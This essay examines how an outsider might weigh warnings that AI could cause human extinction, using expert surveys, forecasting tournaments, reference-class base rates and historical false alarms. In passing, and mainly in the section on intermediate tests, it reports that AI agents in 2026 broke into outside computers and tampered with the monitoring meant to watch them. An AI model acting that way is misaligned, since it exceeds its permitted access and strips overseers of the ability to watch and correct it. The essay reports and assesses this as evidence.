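In 1968 an outsider could have learned that Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat, but not how large their harvests would become. In 1974 a chemist could have checked the reactions in Molina and Rowland's paper. But nobody could have known in 1968 that the famine forecast would fail, or in 1974 that a hole would open in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

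The predictions succeeded only much later. The magnetic profiles that convinced most geologists appeared 54 years after Wegener's first lectures, and the temperature record bore out Plass after more than four decades. For ozone, confirmation took 13 years, until aircraft measured chlorine monoxide inside the hole in 1987. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before those flights had finished.

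## Expert opinion on AI risk and the first scored forecasts

An outsider has to work out which side is dissenting before applying any of these marks to warnings about AI. The gravest warning is that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Whether this contradicts expert opinion depends on which experts one asks and how likely the person giving the warning thinks the outcome is.

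### From the margin to the 2023 statement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In the 2000s only a few people argued that such a machine might destroy humanity. The best known, Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked outside mainstream AI research. When Müller and Bostrom began a survey of expert opinion in 2012, they found that some people worried about superintelligent AI while others still ignored it or considered it science fiction. The median respondent to their survey, published in 2016 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, already gave even odds that machines would reach a high level of intelligence by about 2040 to 2050.

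In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun did not sign. A list of signatures shows that prominent people share a worry, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

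### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The largest survey to ask about extinction took place in October 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It was sent to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, took part. Each respondent answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

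| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its probability should be no higher. Respondents gave higher answers to it anyway, probably because the wording brought a particular danger to mind. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times apart, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of some rare events. A median of 5 percent is therefore good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it doesn't measure how likely the danger is.

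The answers also varied widely. On the first question, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points, so a quarter of respondents gave at least 19 percent. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. About 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, 38 percent gave at least 10 percent, and one in ten gave at least 25 percent. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

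Eighty-five percent of the researchers did not reply, and those who were worried may have been more willing to take part. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of such machines, the median was also 5 percent. This is strong evidence against the claim that a few campaigners produced the result, but it doesn't show what the other 17,000 researchers think.

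Self-selection can strongly affect other samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject answered nearly the same question. The median answer was already between 40 and 60 percent before the event began.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. A larger survey of AI researchers by another group, published in 2025, had a response rate of only 4 percent. The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a smaller panel that the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute has questioned regularly since mid-2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered one early round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 people working at policy think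 tanks. The panel therefore represents a wider range of specialists than the 2023 survey, and fewer of them build AI.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

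| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023 because the two surveys covered different outcomes. A future in which AI permanently took power but killed few people would count in the 2023 survey but not in this one. Only this survey would include a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the survivors in charge.

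The same experts gave much higher odds to smaller disasters, including a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it did $100 billion in damage, which is less than Hurricane Katrina did. A headline that experts expect an AI catastrophe could refer to any of these results.

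Even careful researchers can misreport a survey of expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected one early result after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out a mistake. The question had asked panelists to predict what the panel would later conclude, but the first version of the report treated their answers as the probability that the event would happen.

### Which side is the dissent

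The surveys make it possible to say, claim by claim, how much company a person has.

| Claim | Standing among specialists |
| --- | --- |
| Society should give research on AI safety more priority | Majority view (70% of AI researchers in 2023) |
| The chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is at least 5% | Narrow majority view (58% in 2023) |
| Such an outcome is more likely than not | Small minority view (only one in ten gave even 25% in 2023) |
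| AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 | Far above the LEAP median, which is 1% even with rapid progress |
| The risk is close to zero | Minority view (42% gave less than 5% in 2023, and not all of them meant zero) |

None of these majorities is close to the 95 percent that Vickers requires. AI researchers have no consensus that catastrophe is likely or that the risk is negligible. Someone sure of disaster and someone sure of safety both disagree with most AI researchers, but neither can claim to stand alone against a united profession as Wegener did, or accuse the other of defying one.

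Well-known people disagree about the risk even more than the survey respondents do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the chance of "doom" ranging from below 0.01 percent for LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Bengio at 20 percent and Hinton at 10 to 20 percent. The figures are second-hand, and the people quoted did not all mean the same thing by doom. But LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared a prize for the same work, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so technical expertise alone evidently does not settle the question.

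### Insiders and sceptics in 2026

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that AI developers sincerely fear their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), senior staff who had stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He wrote that Coxon was right, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels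 AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within days the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown.

Hubinger's estimate is well above LEAP's median forecast, which is 5 percent by 2050 for a less extreme disaster, even assuming rapid progress. Insiders may know about unreleased systems that the panel has not seen. They also work among people who chose the job partly because they think AI is enormously powerful. Coxon gave up a position to issue his warning, which is good evidence that he was sincere but little evidence that he was right.

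The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, replied the next day. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that people at these companies really hold such fears. He objects that technical staff have no special knowledge of how wars or societies work, and that nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He doesn't regard AI as safe, and in October he listed deepfakes, surveillance and a wave of computer break-ins among its harms in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026).

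Marcus's point about the missing account of how extinction would happen is a good reason to keep estimates of extinction well below estimates of serious harm. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the warning. Wegener was right that continents move, though he could not explain how. But he had evidence from fossils and rocks that they had moved, and there is no such evidence for an extinction that hasn't happened.

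Some sceptics instead question the motives behind the warnings. Marcus says that investors put billions more into AI companies whenever somebody predicts the end of the world, and in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI leaders of spreading fear about their own products. If frightening predictions attract money, executives might make them whether or not they believed them, and their warnings would be weak evidence. The argument applies less well to academics with nothing to sell, or to employees who resign.

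### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month discussion among 169 people. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests like Tetlock's. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Neither group changed the other's estimates much.

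According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI specialists' final median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 and 2.1 percent. Some of the gap may come from how people joined. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and 42 percent of the experts had attended its meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

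In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute picked 22 people who disagreed more sharply. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. These are odds of 1:4 and about 1:832, so a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 200 to reach the worried group's view. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

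This result suggests that a few years of news are unlikely to settle the matter, even if both sides are open to evidence. The worried participants thought a catastrophe could still come after an uneventful 2020s, and the sceptics thought that even a startling advance would leave many obstacles to catastrophe.

### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI systems achieved.

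| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favours the experts by a ratio of between 2 and 4. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. But they are far from independent, because all four reflect the same general improvement in language models, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to the individual ones. The results also support the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but do not directly support their view of whether it would kill anyone.

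The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. One explanation is that experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and this expectation happened to be right for AI.

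Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that assumes no change. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the scores give no reason to trust more worried participants over less worried ones, or the reverse. But participants differed little in accuracy and only a few questions concerned AI, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

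Other forecasts show at least that people worried about AI can judge its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 percent chance that very advanced AI would lead to something like extinction. The group's median forecasts of how AI would score in 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. They were forecasting only one year ahead, though, and Tetlock found that forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they look.

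Forecasters have since come to expect faster progress. In 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) put the chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, at 60 percent by 2040. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts also predicted the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Their median for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

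### What counts as an intermediate test

A milestone of this kind tests only the parts of a warning that depend on it. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has several steps, each depending on the one before, and the observations so far bear mostly on the early steps.

| Link | Evidence by late 2026 | Still untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI surpasses people at most mental work | Progress faster than most forecasters expected | Whether and when AI reaches that level across the board |
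| AI systems act against their makers' intentions | Agents broke into outside computers and weakened the monitoring meant to watch them | Whether such conduct reflects lasting goals, and whether it grows or shrinks as systems improve |
| People cannot detect or correct this | Some misbehaviour got past safeguards for a time | Whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves |
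| Loss of control kills or permanently disempowers humanity | None | The whole link |

Some invented numbers show what strong evidence for the early links can do. Suppose that a person gives the four links probabilities of 50, 40, 20 and 25 percent, each on the assumption that the links before it hold. The chance of catastrophe is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01

or 1 percent. If events made the first link certain, the figure would rise to 2 percent, and if they made the second certain too, to 5 percent. That is a large change for a government deciding how much to spend on precautions. It still leaves a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe, and that figure now depends entirely on two links about which there is little evidence. LEAP's experts reason in a similar way, since they think rapid progress would multiply the danger by five but leave it at 10 percent.

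The misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 is harder to interpret than a test score. Some of it happened in tests with safeguards switched off, and an agent that breaks a rule to finish a task may be badly designed rather than hostile. But people only know about the incidents they noticed, which can't show how often agents misbehave undetected. How strong this evidence is depends on what each side expected beforehand. People who warned of misaligned AI had long predicted that capable agents would get around restrictions to reach their goals. Sceptics who expected only ordinary software faults should be somewhat surprised that agents tampered with their own monitoring, while those who expected agents to behave clumsily should be less surprised.

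One sceptic, El Louadi (2025), argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that three things the catastrophe argument requires had never been observed: sustained self-improvement by AI, strategic awareness in AI, and lethal misalignment that cannot be fixed. He concluded that sixty years without them should make people more sceptical. That reasoning is sound, but it also implies that early signs of them must raise the odds of catastrophe. The events of 2026 look more like early signs of strategic awareness than anything El Louadi described. Nobody has yet observed sustained self-improvement or unfixable lethal misalignment in full.

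He also took the fall in annual gains on MMLU, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores on an exam can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach the top, however quickly the systems are improving. This made the gains a poor intermediate test, because they would almost certainly have shrunk whichever side was right.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The later steps toward catastrophe may never be tested as clearly. Some of LEAP's forecasters expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a large one can happen, and the panel's experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release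 of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If governments do step in and no catastrophe follows, it will be hard to tell, as with the Y2K bug, whether the precautions worked or the risk was always small.

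## What the historical rates imply for warnings about AI

Since nobody can yet observe the later steps toward an AI catastrophe, many sceptics judge the warning by how earlier warnings of doom turned out. For a century people have forecast that some technology would soon wreck civilisation, and none has. That record is evidence, but its weight depends on which forecasts one counts.

### A century of failed alarms

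In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) starts with a British leader's warning between the world wars that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close at hand. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was "moving ineluctably" toward nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller thinks people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism before they became alarmed about AI.

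In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies sees the fear of AI as one more in a series of panics, and thinks that every earlier one proved mistaken. His examples include forecasts of hunger. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s other writers thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, though it now has 8 billion.

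The argument is stronger if something leads people to make such forecasts whether or not the danger is real. Ben Landau-Taylor describes such a process in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). First, intellectuals identify, usually with sound reasoning, something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some of them then argue, from much shakier assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest.

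Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of this sort before 1918. In the nineteenth century some British intellectuals worried that industry would end when coal ran out, but the public paid little attention. He thinks the First World War created a lasting demand for stories in which technology destroys its makers. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* finds a much older template in religious prophecy, where a warning leads to a time of trials and then to a climax that threatens humanity's survival.

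The computer scientist Ben Recht is most suspicious of the numbers. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argues that charts and simulations give old fears an "illusory objectivity", as the World3 model did for fears of overpopulation. He also argues that AI forecasters deserve no credit for predicting rapid progress, because their scenarios are "design documents, not forecasts" that record what companies with trillions of dollars intend to build.

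The strongest version of this argument uses likelihood ratios. If eminent people and elaborate models support forecasts of doom about equally often whether or not the danger is real, their support for the AI warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It should then barely move an outsider's estimate from the base rate, which looks very low. The argument does not show that AI is safe, and Landau-Taylor accepts that each forecast must be judged on its technical merits.

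### Replies to the argument

Scott Alexander, who checked the list of supposedly ridiculed scientists, answers the argument on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues that one false alarm proves only that false alarms happen, and that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. A sceptic who wanted to use history against a new warning would have to show that false alarms are more common than missed warnings, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

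People who warn about AI also sometimes choose historical examples because they fit the argument. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This shows only that experts are sometimes wrong when they call something impossible. Examples chosen to support a conclusion are weak evidence, whichever side they favour.

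Some entries on the sceptics' lists were not false alarms. Palladium includes ozone-destroying gases and acid rain among the problems that industry solved, but governments had acted on those warnings. As Palladium also notes, most wealthy countries made pollution controls compulsory. Lewis mocks a pundit for saying in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and puts the Covid-19 death toll at 7 million, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer to the truth than Lewis suggests.

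Other warnings were partly right. Politicians between the wars feared that bombers would destroy cities, and bombers did destroy much of Dresden and Tokyo, though civilisation survived. Even the fear of coffee, often cited as a silly panic, had some basis. Kings worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people who met in them helped bring about the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

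Nuclear war is an awkward case for the sceptics. Lewis leaves it off his list of panics because he thinks it posed a real threat to humanity's existence, so he concedes that a warning can be sound even if the disaster never comes. Mueller quotes a newspaper editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented a nuclear war, the people who raised the alarm may deserve some of the credit. Morgenthau's version of the warning has held up worst, because he said that nothing could be done.

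Few past scares were warnings of human extinction backed by leading specialists. Victorians feared that trains would injure passengers or drive them mad. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly rejected the idea. By contrast, many AI researchers think there is at least a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something as bad.

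At least one precedent is closer. In 1950 Szilard, by then one of the world's leading nuclear physicists, publicised the idea of a "cobalt bomb" whose fallout could kill everyone on Earth. Nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor argues that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the planet. One or two cases are too few to calculate a rate, so anyone who wants a number has to use a broader class of cases that resemble AI less.

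### The choice of reference class

| Reference class | What the record gives | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts that technology will soon end civilisation | No hits | Few people might be left to record a hit |
| Warnings that many specialists support | No usable count | Nobody has compiled a fair list |
| Health hazards in the news | 18 of 31 true in Mazur's sample | None threatened humanity as a whole |
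| Events that killed at least 10% of humanity | About 0.2% a year | Includes no disaster caused by a machine |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | About a 4% chance of extinction | Rests on an assumption, since no invention has caused extinction |
| Arrival of a more capable species | An average of about 7%, from a range of 0 to 67% | AI is not an animal |

One way to escape the bias in lists of warnings is to count disasters instead. Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2 percent a year. Deadlier events were rarer in proportion, so his figures imply that

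annual chance of an event that kills at least a share r of humanity ≈ 0.0002 / r

For r = 0.1, a tenth of humanity, this gives a rate of 0.2 percent a year, or about 5 percent over 25 years. That estimate could be too low because records of early disasters are incomplete, or too high because there have been far fewer large famines and wars since about 1960.

All eleven events were epidemics, wars or famines. Steinhardt, who works on AI, concludes that being a new technology is no reason to expect a catastrophe, since no new technology has caused one on this scale. He worries about AI because it resembles the things that have caused them. It can copy itself, as a germ does, and people may be able to train AI systems to coordinate in groups larger than any army. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 percent for the next 25 years, based on his own judgment rather than the historical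 count.

The count is even less useful for estimating the risk of extinction. Extending the formula to r = 1, where everyone dies, gives 0.02 percent a year, but there are no data anywhere near that point. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits 111 types of curve to past war deaths and reports astronomically low odds of extinction through war. The estimate depends mostly on which curve one extends beyond the data.

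In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff compares many reference classes and gives most weight to the arrival of a new intelligent species, because people who warn about AI often use that comparison. The same extinction data give very different rates depending on which species are included in the class. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so the rate is 50 percent if the class contains only humans. The other seven species of great ape have caused no known extinctions, so the average for great apes is 50/8, or about 6 percent. Averaged over some 450 species of primate, the rate is 0.1 percent.

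The result also depends on the method of averaging. Across his classes, the ordinary mean chance that AI causes human extinction within fifty years is about 4 percent, while the geometric mean, which gives the lowest estimates much more influence, is about 0.03 percent. His estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control are much higher, with averages of roughly 16 to 26 percent.

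Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep responding with the class that favours its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That is a good reason to do it, but his results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so they are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it.

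### Working the odds

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the answer depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose that 5 percent of all doomsday claims prove correct, compared with 20 percent of warnings that many specialists support and 40 percent of warnings about hazards that governments regulate. Suppose also that the AI warning's features have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 if they look more like those of past failures, or 4 if they look more like those of vindicated dissents. A base rate of 20 percent is odds of 1:4, and multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives 1:1, or 50 percent.

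The narrower class of predicted civilisational collapse has no hits, but that does not make its rate zero, any more than ten safe flights make a crash impossible. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, treats every possible rate as equally likely before the count and gives

estimated rate = (hits + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no hits in 10 cases, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8 percent. With no hits in 50, it is 1/52, or about 2 percent.

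| Starting rate | Where it comes from | Result with a ratio of 0.5 | Result with a ratio of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | No collapse in 50 forecasts | 1% | 7% |
| 5% | Invented | 3% | 17% |
| 8% | No collapse in 10 forecasts | 4% | 27% |
| 20% | Invented | 11% | 50% |
| 40% | Invented | 25% | 73% |

The three invented base rates give results from 3 to 73 percent, and a reader who accepts the collapse class could go as low as 1 percent. The results also depend on the assumption built into Laplace's rule. Freitas-Groff's figure for threatening inventions comes from a similar rule, (hits + 0.5) / (cases + 1), which assumes in advance that very high and very low rates are more likely than middling ones. With no hits in 12 cases, that rule gives about 4 percent, while Laplace's gives 7, nearly twice as much.

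Likelihood ratios are just as fragile. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* abandons an earlier method of adjusting a personal estimate with such ratios, concluding that the method was wrong and had cut the estimated risk more than tenfold. The revised figures are 42.22 percent from the arguments alone and 17.42 percent with everything considered, but two decimal places are not justified when the choice of method can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

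### Serious hazards that would not kill everyone

A warning can correctly identify a hazard even if it is wrong that the hazard will cause extinction. Marcus accepts that AI poses many dangers but rejects the claim that it will kill everyone by 2030. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* makes a similar distinction by comparing AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. On that view, the harm would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways instead of happening suddenly, as in a nuclear attack.

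The 20 and 40 percent base rates therefore apply to the claim that AI is a serious hazard. The chance of extinction needs another factor:

P(extinction) = P(serious hazard) × P(everyone dies | serious hazard)

If the first factor is 50 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.5 percent when the second factor is 1 in 100 and 10 percent when it is 1 in 5. Steinhardt's formula would suggest a second factor of 1 in 100 for an event that kills at least 1 percent of humanity. But epidemics tend to fade as people become immune, and famines end when harvests recover, whereas people who warn about AI imagine an opponent that could keep looking for survivors. Freitas-Groff similarly says that something with aims of its own is likely to do more damage than an accident.

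### Many alarms, one fear

Laplace's rule assumes that the cases are independent, but Mueller's examples from Wells to Morgenthau are mostly forecasts of another great war, so most of them were right or wrong together. Some people also appear in more than one case. Paul Ehrlich, for example, led one of the main early papers on nuclear winter after his famine forecast had failed.

Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as households, use a formula that gives a rough correction:

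effective cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the average correlation between them, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for copies. If ρ is 0.1, a value made up for illustration, 50 cases count as about 8.5 independent ones, and Laplace's rule gives about 10 percent instead of 2. Adding more examples of the same fear therefore strengthens the argument much less than it seems to.

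### Why nobody records a correct extinction forecast

Any list of extinction forecasts compiled by a living person will include none that came true. If 100 planets each build a machine with a 50 percent chance of killing all their inhabitants, and another 100 each build one with a 1 percent chance, about 50 of the first group and 99 of the second will survive. Historians on every surviving planet will find forecasts of extinction and no extinction, whichever risk their planet took, and many will conclude that the forecasters were foolish.

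An outside observer would learn something from a planet's survival, since survivors are about twice as likely to be of the safe kind (99 to 50). Philosophers disagree about whether the planet's inhabitants can reason this way, because they could never have observed the other outcome. Even if the inhabitants can, their survival favours safety by only about 2 to 1.

Humans have survived natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes for about 200,000 years, and researchers can check whether that record is misleading by looking at how long related species lasted. They can't do the same check for AI because no other species is known to have built it.

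This bias does not excuse most of the failed alarms. Famines and wars leave witnesses, and the famine that Ehrlich forecast never began. Survivors could also record the collapse of a civilisation, so the collapse class is somewhat better evidence than a list of extinction forecasts. If an extinction warning also implies smaller disasters or earlier steps, people can test those predictions before any extinction.

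Mueller complains that a forecast of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade can never be shown wrong, because if people survive the decade, the forecasters can say they were 90 percent right. He is correct that survival would hardly test the forecast, just as 25 years of peace hardly tested the estimates of the risk of nuclear war. But survival would also be weak evidence for a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1 percent, since it would favour the sceptic's estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11 (0.999/0.9).

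An essay republished by HumanProgress (2023), which compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, quotes the writer Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asking how many years the world must fail to end before people admit that their reason for expecting the end was wrong. If the risk were a steady 10 percent a decade, humanity would have a 48 percent chance of lasting seventy years, so counting years is a very slow test. It is even slower for AI because the warning concerns machines more capable than people, so the years before anyone builds one hardly count. A more useful answer to Brand would specify an observable behavior to expect from such machines, or the ones just before them, if the warning is right.

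Yudkowsky came close to giving a date when he wrote that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of them should start in about 2028, but "a fair chance" is too vague to score.

### Present AI warnings on the marks of vindicated dissent

The features that seemed to distinguish sound dissents from mistaken ones can at least help an outsider decide whether to use a likelihood ratio of 0.5 or 4.

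| Mark | Case for the AI warnings | Case against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Many come from leading academic researchers | An estimate of the chance of extinction is an opinion, not a research result |
| Isolation | The argument began when few people feared AI | The news is now full of other alarms about AI |
| Expertise | Some of the people giving them build the systems | Building AI teaches nobody how societies collapse |
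| Stakes | Some gave up jobs to speak out | Some run companies that gain if AI seems immensely powerful |
| Mechanism | Agents have already evaded limits on their behaviour | Nobody has tested the path from there to extinction |
| Measured trend | AI's abilities are growing fast | Ability is not the same as harm |
| Independent evidence | Theory, laboratory tests and real incidents all supply some | Each supports a different link in the chain |
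| Risky prediction | Some people predicted the rapid progress and the evasive agents | No prediction about a permanent loss of control has come true |
| Scope to adapt | Competition discourages companies from slowing down | Customers and governments have reasons to demand control |

The science writer Philip Ball would count expertise in AI against the warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that the industry itself has imposed the story of extinction. These arguments may be a reason to discount what executives say, but they are a weaker reason to discount the warning, which Yudkowsky and others developed before today's leading AI companies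 existed. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire people to found those companies.

Successful predictions are the best evidence on the list. Recht is right that a forecaster who copies a company's plans shows little insight when the company carries them out. But the plans are still a reason to expect more capable AI, since someone is spending a great deal of money to build it. Recht's objection also doesn't apply to the agents that broke into outside computers, because no company planned that.

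The hardest criterion to judge is how much room people have to adapt. Indian farmers could profit from growing more wheat, and AI companies can similarly profit from building systems that follow instructions. That incentive encourages companies to fix faults that customers notice, but it works less well if a system behaves only until it has the means not to, or if a company fears that a rival will get ahead.

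Judged by these marks, the AI warnings are on balance stronger than the average doomsday claim, which rarely has support from leading specialists or any confirmed prediction. They are much weaker than the ozone warning of 1974, when chemists could test almost every step in a laboratory. A ratio somewhat above 1 seems reasonable for the claim that AI is a serious hazard. The marks give little guidance on the claim of extinction, because the evidence for it covers only the earlier links.

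### The same marks applied to those who dismiss the risk

Some sceptics say only that nobody has proved that AI will cause human extinction, which is true. Others are certain that the claim is false, and a position that confident needs evidence of its own. Lewis calls the threat "nonsense with no basis in fact", and HumanProgress describes Yudkowsky as "utterly wrong".

The two sides are fairly even in expertise. Recht works on machine learning, while Mueller and Lewis study war and security, which is the kind of knowledge Marcus finds missing among AI engineers. Both sides also have a stake in the debate. A company that wants light regulation benefits if the public thinks the danger is imaginary. Ball's rule that working in the industry makes people less reliable would also apply to any employee who says AI is safe.

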